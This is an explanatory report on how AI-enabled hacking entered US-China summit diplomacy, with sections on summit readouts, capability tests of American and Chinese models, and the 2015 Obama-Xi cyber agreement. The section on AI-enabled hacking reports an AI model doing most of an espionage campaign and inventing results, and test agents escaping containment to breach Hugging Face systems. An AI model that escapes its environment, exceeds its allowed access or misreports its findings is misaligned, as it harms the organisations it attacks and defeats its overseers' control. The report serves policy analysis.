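# AI and cyber risk on the agenda of US-China summits

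## What does it mean for AI and cyber risk to be on a summit agenda?

A US-China summit is a meeting between the presidents of the two countries. Some summits take place during a visit to one of the capitals, and others alongside a larger gathering, such as the yearly leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement on hacking in 2015, and Joe Biden and Xi reached a first understanding on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023. By 2026 the two subjects had begun to merge, because AI models could do a substantial part of the work in an intrusion or attack on computer systems. An intrusion or attack that uses AI in this way is called an AI-enabled cyber operation.

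Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. The meetings produced official talks on AI and a plan for a line of communication on serious AI incidents, but no agreement to limit offensive cyber operations. It is hard to establish whether the two men discussed AI-enabled hacking, because neither government publishes a transcript. Outsiders have to rely on advance briefings, remarks to reporters and two written accounts that often differ, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

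### How officials prepare a leaders' meeting

Officials usually hold hundreds of calls and meetings before a summit, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Unpacking the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Sarah Beran led that work for Biden's 2023 and 2024 meetings with Xi, as senior director for China on the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates foreign and security policy. In Pekingology's *Behind the Scenes of U.S.-China Summitry* (2025), a podcast episode from a Washington think tank, she said that each side first needs an authorised channel, meaning officials with permission to negotiate. Each government then has to decide what it wants, which may be deliverables (results it can announce), good photographs, or a conversation that clears up a misunderstanding and never reaches the press.

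Much of the working-level effort goes into travel and protocol. In the US-China Business Council's *Trump-Xi Summit*, an interview from early 2026, Beran said that a state visit moves about 900 people from the United States to China, and that arrangements for them take over the conversation six weeks to two months ahead. Progress on policy is slower, because the diplomats involved rarely control the agencies that would have to act. She gave the example of 2023, when the US government wanted China to curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The Chinese foreign ministry had no authority over the police, so the Americans had to find another channel to the officials who did. In her account, only a meeting between the presidents can make separate Chinese ministries act together. The problem is probably worse for hacking, since the people who would have to keep a promise about it work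 in intelligence services and armed forces, which diplomats do not command.

The last stage before the presidents is usually a meeting of ministers. Under Biden, the main channel ran between the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. In 2026 it ran between economic officials, and the same few names recur:

- Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads for the United States;
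- Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, who is Trump's chief trade official;
- He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, whom Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) describes as China's lead person for economic and trade affairs with the United States;
- Li Chenggang, a Chinese trade negotiator;
- Liao Min, China's vice finance minister.

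Bessent, Greer and He met on 20 September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, days before Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) described the purpose as preparing possible agreements on trade, AI and other issues. The same three held a video call on 6 November, before the Shenzhen meeting later that month. A week after the call, the two governments convened their new trade council for the first time, as AsiaOne's *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026) reported.

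None of these five officials runs an intelligence service or a military cyber command. They seem to have taken up AI largely because theirs was the channel that worked. Beran told The Wire China in March 2026 that the two governments had an economic channel and a leaders' channel, but almost no high-level conversation on AI safety, arms control or Taiwan. She served under Biden and compares Trump's preparations with her own, so readers may want to discount her criticism a little. But a commentator in Policy Magazine's *Letter from Washington* similarly wrote that the talks ran between Trump and Xi and between Bessent and He, and that officials below them, especially on the US side, lacked the authority to make trade-offs.

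Beran told Pekingology that almost nobody except the two presidents speaks in the leaders' session, even with some fifteen officials on each side of the table. She was surprised by how much of the time Xi spent on China's domestic affairs, which leaves little time for any one item on a long agenda. She also thought that in Trump's second term Chinese officials could not know the agenda when the meeting began. If so, the presidents may skip a subject that ministers have spent weeks preparing and discuss one that nobody prepared.

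### How the two governments report it

A readout is a government's own written account of a meeting, published afterwards. The White House may also publish a fact sheet listing the outcomes. Beran recalled that under Obama, officials sometimes negotiated a single joint text until three or four in the morning for days on end. Under Biden, each government wrote its own statement, and negotiators settled only the wording of the few results they shared. When sentences in two readouts match, it is usually because officials negotiated them so that both bureaucracies would start from the same list of tasks.

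Beran expects friction later where the two governments' accounts diverge. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, the governments described their understanding on export licences for rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) in different terms. A week later, the White House changed the statement on its website without announcing the change. Beran told the US-China Business Council that she suspects Chinese pressure.

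Omissions are harder to interpret. Semafor's *US, China readouts tell two opposing stories* compared the two governments' accounts of the first day in Beijing in May 2026. The White House covered Iran's nuclear programme, the Strait of Hormuz and Chinese investment in the United States. The Chinese readout mentioned none of these but included a stark warning over Taiwan, which the White House left out. Each government was writing for its own audiences. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* explains that Chinese officials also use readouts to convey positions and expectations to Washington and the rest of the world.

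A mention also does not prove that the presidents discussed a subject. Graham Webster, writing for the EastWest Institute about an earlier round of US and Chinese documents, thought the official list of topics was too long for the leaders to have covered in one short meeting. He suggested that Chinese officials may include an item to signal that the top leaders still support work at lower levels of government.

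If public statements from a summit don't mention a topic, that is only weak evidence that the governments reached no understanding on it, because some understandings are never published. Beran calls these "no-profile" understandings. Outsiders learn of them from leaks, or by watching what each government stops doing. She thinks it is clear that the US government made one after the October 2025 meeting, when it held off on new measures against China.

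### Five levels of evidence

It helps to sort the evidence that a subject was on the agenda by its strength. The examples below use two invented countries, Norland and Sudland, which share a polluted river and whose presidents are about to meet.

1. Officials or unnamed sources say beforehand that someone will raise the subject. *A Norland official tells a newspaper that the president will bring up the river.*
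2. A participant says that it came up. *On the flight home, Norland's president tells reporters, "We talked about the river."*
3. One government's written account mentions it. *Norland's readout has a sentence on the river and Sudland's has none.*
4. Both written accounts record the same outcome. *Both readouts announce that the two countries' water engineers will meet in the spring.*
5. There is a text with commitments. *The two governments publish a page in which each promises to keep mercury below a stated limit.*

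Level one is a statement of intent, and plans change, sometimes during the meeting itself. Level two depends on one person's memory and motives. At level three, a government has committed itself in writing, though perhaps only to having said something. Level four adds more than a second document, because the other government has now accepted a description of the result. That result can still have little substance. According to Beran, US government lawyers do not let officials write "agreement" in such documents, so much of what the two countries settle appears as a plan to talk or to resume talking.

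Level five matters most when one government later accuses the other of breaking its word. Beran advised American negotiators to "make sure you have a written text", because their Chinese counterparts arrive with full records of past talks and know where the loopholes are.

The scale doesn't measure importance or compliance. A private warning from one president to the other could have more effect than a published document and still rank no higher than level two. A government can also sign a level-five text and then fail to follow it.

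With AI, it is especially easy to rate a specific risk too high because the broader topic is on the agenda. If both governments record that they will hold talks on "AI risks", AI is at level four. AI-enabled hacking might still be at level one, because "AI risks" can cover faulty medical software, autonomous weapons or a dozen other things. Its level depends on the evidence about hacking specifically.

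### What "cyber risk" can mean

The term "cyber risk" is nearly as vague. It can refer to at least four kinds of operation, and governments view some of them differently from others.

Cyber espionage means breaking into computer systems to copy information, such as a foreign ministry's email or the design of an aircraft engine, without disrupting the systems. In pre-positioning, an intruder keeps hidden access to another country's essential systems so that it can disrupt them later, and it may touch nothing for years. A disruptive attack causes damage, such as a power cut or the loss of a hospital's records. Power and hospitals are part of critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, along with water, telecommunications and finance. Private groups also commit cybercrime, stealing money or locking up a company's files until it pays.

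AI adds a fifth possibility, which is harm that nobody ordered. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. A company might set one to look for weak points in its own network. The agent could follow a connection into a supplier's systems abroad and, while testing them, shut down the pumps at a waterworks. The affected country would see a foreign intrusion into its critical infrastructure, even though no one meant to attack anything.

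A government's view of each kind of cyber operation depends on whether it conducts such operations and how much it stands to lose from them. The United States and China both spy through computer networks to learn what the other intends, so neither has much reason to offer to stop. Either might still want to rule out a narrow type of spying, such as stealing trade secrets to give to companies, which was the subject of the 2015 agreement. Pre-positioning, which means gaining access to another country's systems before a conflict, gives military planners an option in a war and perhaps deters one. But it looks like preparation for an attack to a country that finds foreign hackers in its power grid.

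Disruptive attacks in peacetime are easier to renounce, since both economies run on vulnerable computers and the danger of escalation is obvious. Beran told The Wire China that a massive cyberattack on civilian critical infrastructure is one of the few events that could cause a real break in relations. Cybercrime also harms both countries, although a government may be slow to pursue gangs that rob only foreigners or that do favours for the government. Harm caused by an AI agent that nobody directed benefits no one, so it should be the least awkward of the five for officials to discuss.

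AI gives governments conflicting incentives. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an order that Trump signed in June 2026 frames AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". A government that holds both views will want protection from other countries' AI-enabled operations without giving up its own.

These categories are also much harder to tell apart in a computer network than on paper. Espionage and pre-positioning begin with the same steps, so a defender who discovers an intruder has to guess at the purpose. The defender also has to work out who carried out the operation and on whose behalf, which is called attribution. A government that wanted to forbid pre-positioning but keep spying would need some way to show which of the two it was doing.

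### What the US government means by "super intelligence"

In American documents from late September 2026 onwards, "super intelligence" or "SI" often replaces "AI". On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Existing statutes keep the old term unless Congress changes them.

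In the AI industry the word, usually written "superintelligence", refers instead to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella also found departments using both terms on the same page.

A few days before the order, the White House used the new term in its fact sheet on the September summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Under the US definition, both names refer to AI in general, including systems already in use, and neither implies that the two governments were negotiating over machines smarter than people.

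### The leaders' meetings

In May 2026 Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) expected four meetings between Trump and Xi that year, including one at the G20 summit in Miami. Three had taken place by the end of November. With the earlier meetings that bear on hacking or AI, the list runs:

- 25 September 2015: Obama and Xi, Washington
- 15 November 2023: Biden and Xi, Woodside, California
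- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, Lima
- 30 October 2025: Trump and Xi, Busan, South Korea
- 14–15 May 2026: Trump and Xi, Beijing
- September 2026: Trump and Xi, Washington (the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* gave the 24th as the planned date)
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, during the APEC meeting

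## What changed in AI-enabled hacking that brought it to the leaders' attention?

The United States and China were arguing about hacking long before AI models could do much of it, and Americans were already complaining about Chinese groups such as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. During 2025, AI models went from assisting human hackers to carrying out most of an operation themselves. Three events made this public before Xi went to Washington in September 2026: an espionage campaign, a model that found thousands of software flaws, and a break-in that nobody had ordered. Actual attacks then rose in the autumn.

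### An espionage campaign run mostly by an AI model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding tool to break into organisations' networks. It disclosed this in November, within weeks of the Busan meeting. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

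Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of exploring networks, testing for weaknesses and sorting stolen data. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

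Claude overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The operators relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools. A skilled human team might have matched the handful of successes in about 30 attempts, but it would have needed far more working hours.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, but published none of the evidence for this attribution. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company that could see the accounts and requests but had a commercial interest in the story, since it also sells Claude for cyber defence. Some security researchers complained at the time that Anthropic had released no technical traces that other defenders could check. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people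 to get open models regulated out of existence. China's foreign ministry replied, as it usually does, that China opposes hacking. Anthropic's account of what the model did seems more reliable than its account of who directed it, because the company had direct records of the model's activity but had to infer who was behind it.

### Claude Mythos and the organisations that could use it

On 7 April 2026, five weeks before Trump travelled to Beijing, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) that it judged too good at finding software flaws for general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar models.

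MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. By the launch, the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in some of the world's most important software. People could no longer check and repair flaws as fast as the model found them. In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, after what *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described as close collaboration with partners, software maintainers and the US government.

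Anthropic produced its counts itself, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, tested the model separately. AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets when told to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. The model also succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

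None of the named launch partners was Chinese. That mattered because Chinese banks, ministries and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. Chinese users can install a patch once the vendor publishes it, but until then the partners know about the flaw and the users don't. Anyone who knows about an unpatched flaw could use it to break into systems running that software. The US government was helping with the programme, and officials in Beijing could not check that it wouldn't exploit the flaws.

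Anthropic had reason to keep Chinese organisations out of Mythos. A model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack, and the company had accused a Chinese state group of misusing a weaker model only months before. In June the US government went further and used export controls to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos, as Martin (2026) recalled in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

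The same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official voiced similar concerns (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By the summer, security officials in the United States and China were worried about each other's use of AI in cyberspace.

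### A break-in that nobody ordered

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that it had detected an intruder in part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the operation as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, though the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible.

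Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the breach (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' abilities in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but they got out. They then attacked from a computer that a customer of a third company had left exposed (Fortune, 2026), so anyone tracing the attack would first have reached an uninvolved party.

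The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and found that one agent had been in its systems for about two and a half days before the main attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

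OpenAI was responsible in the ordinary sense, since it ran the test, but neither it nor any government intended the break-in. Investigators usually start by asking who would gain from an attack, which helps little when nobody would. Both companies are based in the United States, and the matter stayed between them and the police. If the agents had broken into a Chinese state laboratory instead, nobody could have told investigators there that it was an accident for at least five days, and the investigators might not have believed it afterwards.

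Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests the same summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concluded that the Hugging Face intruder used existing methods with new speed and autonomy.

Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argued that what a model had done was more important news than that week's dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models other countries should use.

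### The rise in attacks from September 2026

For most of 2026, officials warned of a surge in attacks that had not happened. Software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still described an unprecedented rise in incidents as a "real prospect" for the coming months.

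Three weeks later the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Attackers were running software designed for authorised security testing on cheap open models, or on commercial models using access bought from illegal resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the tool.

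The NCSC's statement came five days after the Shenzhen meeting, too late to have shaped the summit agendas. American officials had already planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Xi in September, so they were probably responding more to models' demonstrated capabilities and the cases of the previous ten months than to any count of attacks.

### What AI changes for an attacker, and what it doesn't

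The most obvious change is that hacking takes less human labour. An AI agent can search a network exhaustively, learn from each failure and work through the night, and one person can supervise several agents at once. The NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

The cost of AI-enabled hacking has also fallen a long way. On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a research company with fairly good security. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168 and in as little as 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). At such prices a group no longer needs a large budget or a staff of experts. This is probably the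 change that matters most for diplomacy, because the two governments can at least try to restrain their own agencies but have much less control over thousands of small groups that can now carry out serious attacks.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited in the autumn was novel, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The AI tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. Martin said AI was reducing the margin for error among organisations that neglect the basics. An agent could now take minutes to find an exposed hospital password that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

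The NCSC was describing tools that ordinary attackers already had, so its description is more reassuring about the attacks of autumn 2026 than about later ones. In the Zero Energy test, the OpenAI models faced a network into which AISI had deliberately planted no attack route. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI called the results a rapid advance since April in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

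The test was easier than reality in some ways. The simulated company had no security team to detect and remove the intruder, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The NCSC cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It also thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

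David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. A hospital might lose its own network if its defensive agent makes a mistake, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses only an hour.

### How American and Chinese models compare

American models are the best at hacking, but Chinese models are only months behind, and anyone can download the leading Chinese ones. These models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for others to run and alter. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, so they can watch for misuse and cut users off.

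The fullest public comparison dates from July 2026, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The figures below are average results on The Last Ones, taken from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and AISI's earlier test of Mythos Preview.

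| Model | Country | Weights | Announced | Steps completed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | Closed | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | United States | Closed | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | Open | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Open | July 2026 | 17 |
| Strongest US models in the July test | United States | Closed | By July 2026 | 28.5 |

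Kimi K3 completed the whole range once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the top American models. It never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, which the best American models achieved in about half of the tasks.

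These scores measure what a model can do when safeguards don't stop it. The testers disabled the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. They didn't need to disable Kimi K3's, which didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the American models, even though it is weaker.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated that the best open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, although DeepSeek's got less far. Using a different index, the research organisation Epoch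 AI puts the gap at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Later tests support the estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports that Moonshot's new model equalled an American model from June whose use Anthropic restricts. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On one simulated company network, it completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too small a difference to rank them. Neither model could solve Zero Energy, so the newest OpenAI models remain well ahead. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

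The American lead is real, but restricting access to a model like Mythos gives defenders months rather than years. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall a model once people have copied it. The spread of models in both directions also makes attribution harder. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American model, and a criminal in any country can now download a Chinese one, so investigators learn very little about who an attacker works for by identifying the model used.

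## What did the 2015 Obama-Xi cyber agreement promise, and did it work?

The presidents of the United States and China have agreed to limit hacking only once, on 25 September 2015. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal business secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. Chinese break-ins at Western companies were falling steeply at the time, but the decline had started more than a year earlier. Some observers hailed the agreement as a turning point, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

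### The pressure before Xi's visit

In February 2013 Mandiant, an American security company, published evidence that a unit of the Chinese army had been stealing from foreign companies for years. Obama raised the subject with Xi at their first summit, at Sunnylands in California that June. But Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, had just begun to leak documents about US surveillance, so Chinese state media could accuse Washington of hypocrisy.

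In May 2014 the US government charged five officers of the same unit, the first criminal charges against state employees for this kind of hacking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts and names five companies and a trade union as victims. Prosecutors alleged that one officer copied designs for the pipes of a nuclear power plant from Westinghouse in 2010, while Westinghouse was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company over building such plants in China. Another allegedly took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including production costs and legal advice on a trade dispute. China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues, as Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.

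The officers were unlikely to face an American court, so the charges mostly just embarrassed China, while sanctions could cost it money. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of people and companies that took part in serious hacking or profited from it. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit, the Washington Post reported that officials were drafting sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. One official told the Post that the move "tells China, enough is enough" (quoted in The Hill's *WH drafting possible sanctions against China for hacks*).

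Americans were also angry about a different kind of theft. Hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, and taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. US intelligence agencies blamed China, but the administration had not formally done so by the time of the visit, according to The Washington Times (2015).

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to impose the sanctions before Xi arrived or use the threat of them to win concessions. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the senior Communist Party official in charge of the police and security services, to meet with American intelligence and law enforcement officials for four days (GigaLaw's *Obama Administration Debates Cyberwarfare Sanctions Against China*, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that the talks ended with an all-night session that produced "substantial agreement" on several points, and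 that the White House put the sanctions on hold without ruling them out. Unlike the economic officials who prepared the 2026 summits, Meng had authority over some of the agencies that would have to keep a promise about hacking.

### What the two governments promised

The White House set out the results in *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), a fact sheet dated 25 September, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) the next day. The cyber passages match almost word for word, apart from which country comes first. Because both governments published the same commitment, the agreement is at level five, the top of the scale of evidence. It was not a treaty, though, and neither document provides for inspections or penalties.

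The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, refrain from stealing business secrets, work on international norms for how states behave online, and hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime. Only the promise on business secrets, which was narrow, limited what either government could do.

| Words in the clause | What they cover | What they leave out |
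|---|---|---|
| "conduct or knowingly support" | Hacking by government agencies, or by others with their knowing help | Hackers whom officials ignore or can deny knowing about |
| "cyber-enabled theft" | Copying information through computer networks | Break-ins that take nothing, and damage to systems |
| "trade secrets or other confidential business information" | Designs, costs, negotiating plans | Government files and personnel records |
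| "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" | Theft on behalf of a business | The same theft for military or intelligence purposes |

The clause plainly covers what prosecutors said had happened at Westinghouse. It doesn't cover the theft of the personnel records, the Chinese operation that most upset Americans that summer, because that was ordinary espionage against a government. It also doesn't cover pre-positioning, since an intruder who keeps hidden access to a power grid may never steal anything, or an attack that shuts the grid down.

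Other cases are hard to classify as military or commercial espionage. In August 2014 the United States charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of technology for three American military aircraft. China could have used the designs to build better warplanes, to help its commercial aircraft makers, or both. The security company FireEye often saw hackers take similar data, including navigation technology. *Redline Drawn*, its 2016 study of Chinese hacking, said that investigators can't firmly classify such a theft without knowing who ends up using the data. A victim can usually find out which files an intruder opened, but not who in China received them.

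"Knowingly support" is just as hard to test. Xi told Obama that with 1.3 billion people he could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil. Obama said at their joint news conference that he completely understood this, but wanted Xi to show that the government was not sponsoring the hacking and would act against private hackers when it learned of them (The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). FireEye thought the groups it followed included soldiers, contractors, criminals and "patriotic hackers" acting on their own. If a contractor who spies for the state also sells stolen designs to a manufacturer, his employers can say they didn't know, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

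In a section on technology trade, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also listed a broader statement that states should not support the misappropriation of business secrets to benefit their companies. This statement isn't limited to hacking, so it would also cover bribing an engineer for them. But the two governments affirmed it only as a principle for all states, whereas in the cyber clause each said what it would not do.

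Neither president had to admit to giving anything up. Obama said that the US government does not spy for commercial gain, and Xi said that China strongly opposes the theft of commercial secrets. The Americans also wanted the clause to establish that stealing for companies is wrong while spying for national security is normal. Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, note in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing had called this distinction hypocritical after the Snowden leaks. Beijing still accepted it in 2015, and again in similar agreements with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

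Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute thought that the agreements contained no new policy but made it easier for officials to justify practical steps (*What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*). Obama was also cautious, saying, "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" He added that he would still use sanctions where he had proof.

### The ministerial dialogue and the hotline

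The new dialogue was supposed to meet twice a year, starting before the end of 2015. It would mainly review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help. For example, if American police traced a fraud to a server in Shanghai, they could ask China to preserve the evidence, and ministers would later check whether China had replied. If a request ran into trouble, officials could use the hotline to raise it with someone more senior.

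The first meeting took place in Washington on 1 December 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) records that ministers agreed on what a request should contain and planned a joint exercise with invented incidents. China's delegation included the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, and the United States sent members of its intelligence agencies. Neither country's defence ministry is on the list of participants, although the people the United States had charged the year before were Chinese military officers.

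The hotline took more than fourteen months to set up after the presidents promised it. In December 2015 the ministers agreed only to work out what it was for. At their second meeting, in June 2016, they approved a work plan and decided to test the line before September (*Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue*, 2016). They announced its launch at their third meeting, on 7 December 2016. At the same pace, the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 would open around the end of 2027.

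At the third meeting, the ministers also planned to continue a status report on shared criminal cases and proposed regular exchanges of malicious software samples. But they recommended meeting once a year instead of twice, according to *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). The published summaries of these meetings don't describe officials using the hotline, so it is hard to know how much the hotline helped.

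After Donald Trump took office, he and Xi replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017. Its agenda covered deportations, drugs and fugitives as well as hacking. Both governments reaffirmed the 2015 promises, including the one on business secrets, and said they would keep the hotline (*First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, 2017). They hoped to make enough progress to justify another meeting in 2018, but none seems to have followed. In July 2018 the US State Department said only that it was monitoring China's conduct and might "pursue opportunities for continued dialogue" (Mitchell, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, 2018).

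### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from a study FireEye published nine months after the agreement. The company reviewed activity from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 "compromises", meaning cases in which a group got into a victim's network remotely. American organisations accounted for 182, and the other 80 were in 25 other countries or territories.

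FireEye also plotted how many compromises were active in each month. The number fell by more than 90 per cent, from above 70 in April 2014 to below five in May 2016 (FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016). The decline began in mid-2014. The number dropped further just before Xi's visit in September 2015, and FireEye thought Chinese officials might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity.

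These figures come from one company, which could see only its own customers' networks and the break-ins it was hired to investigate. Using them to judge the agreement also has two more specific problems.

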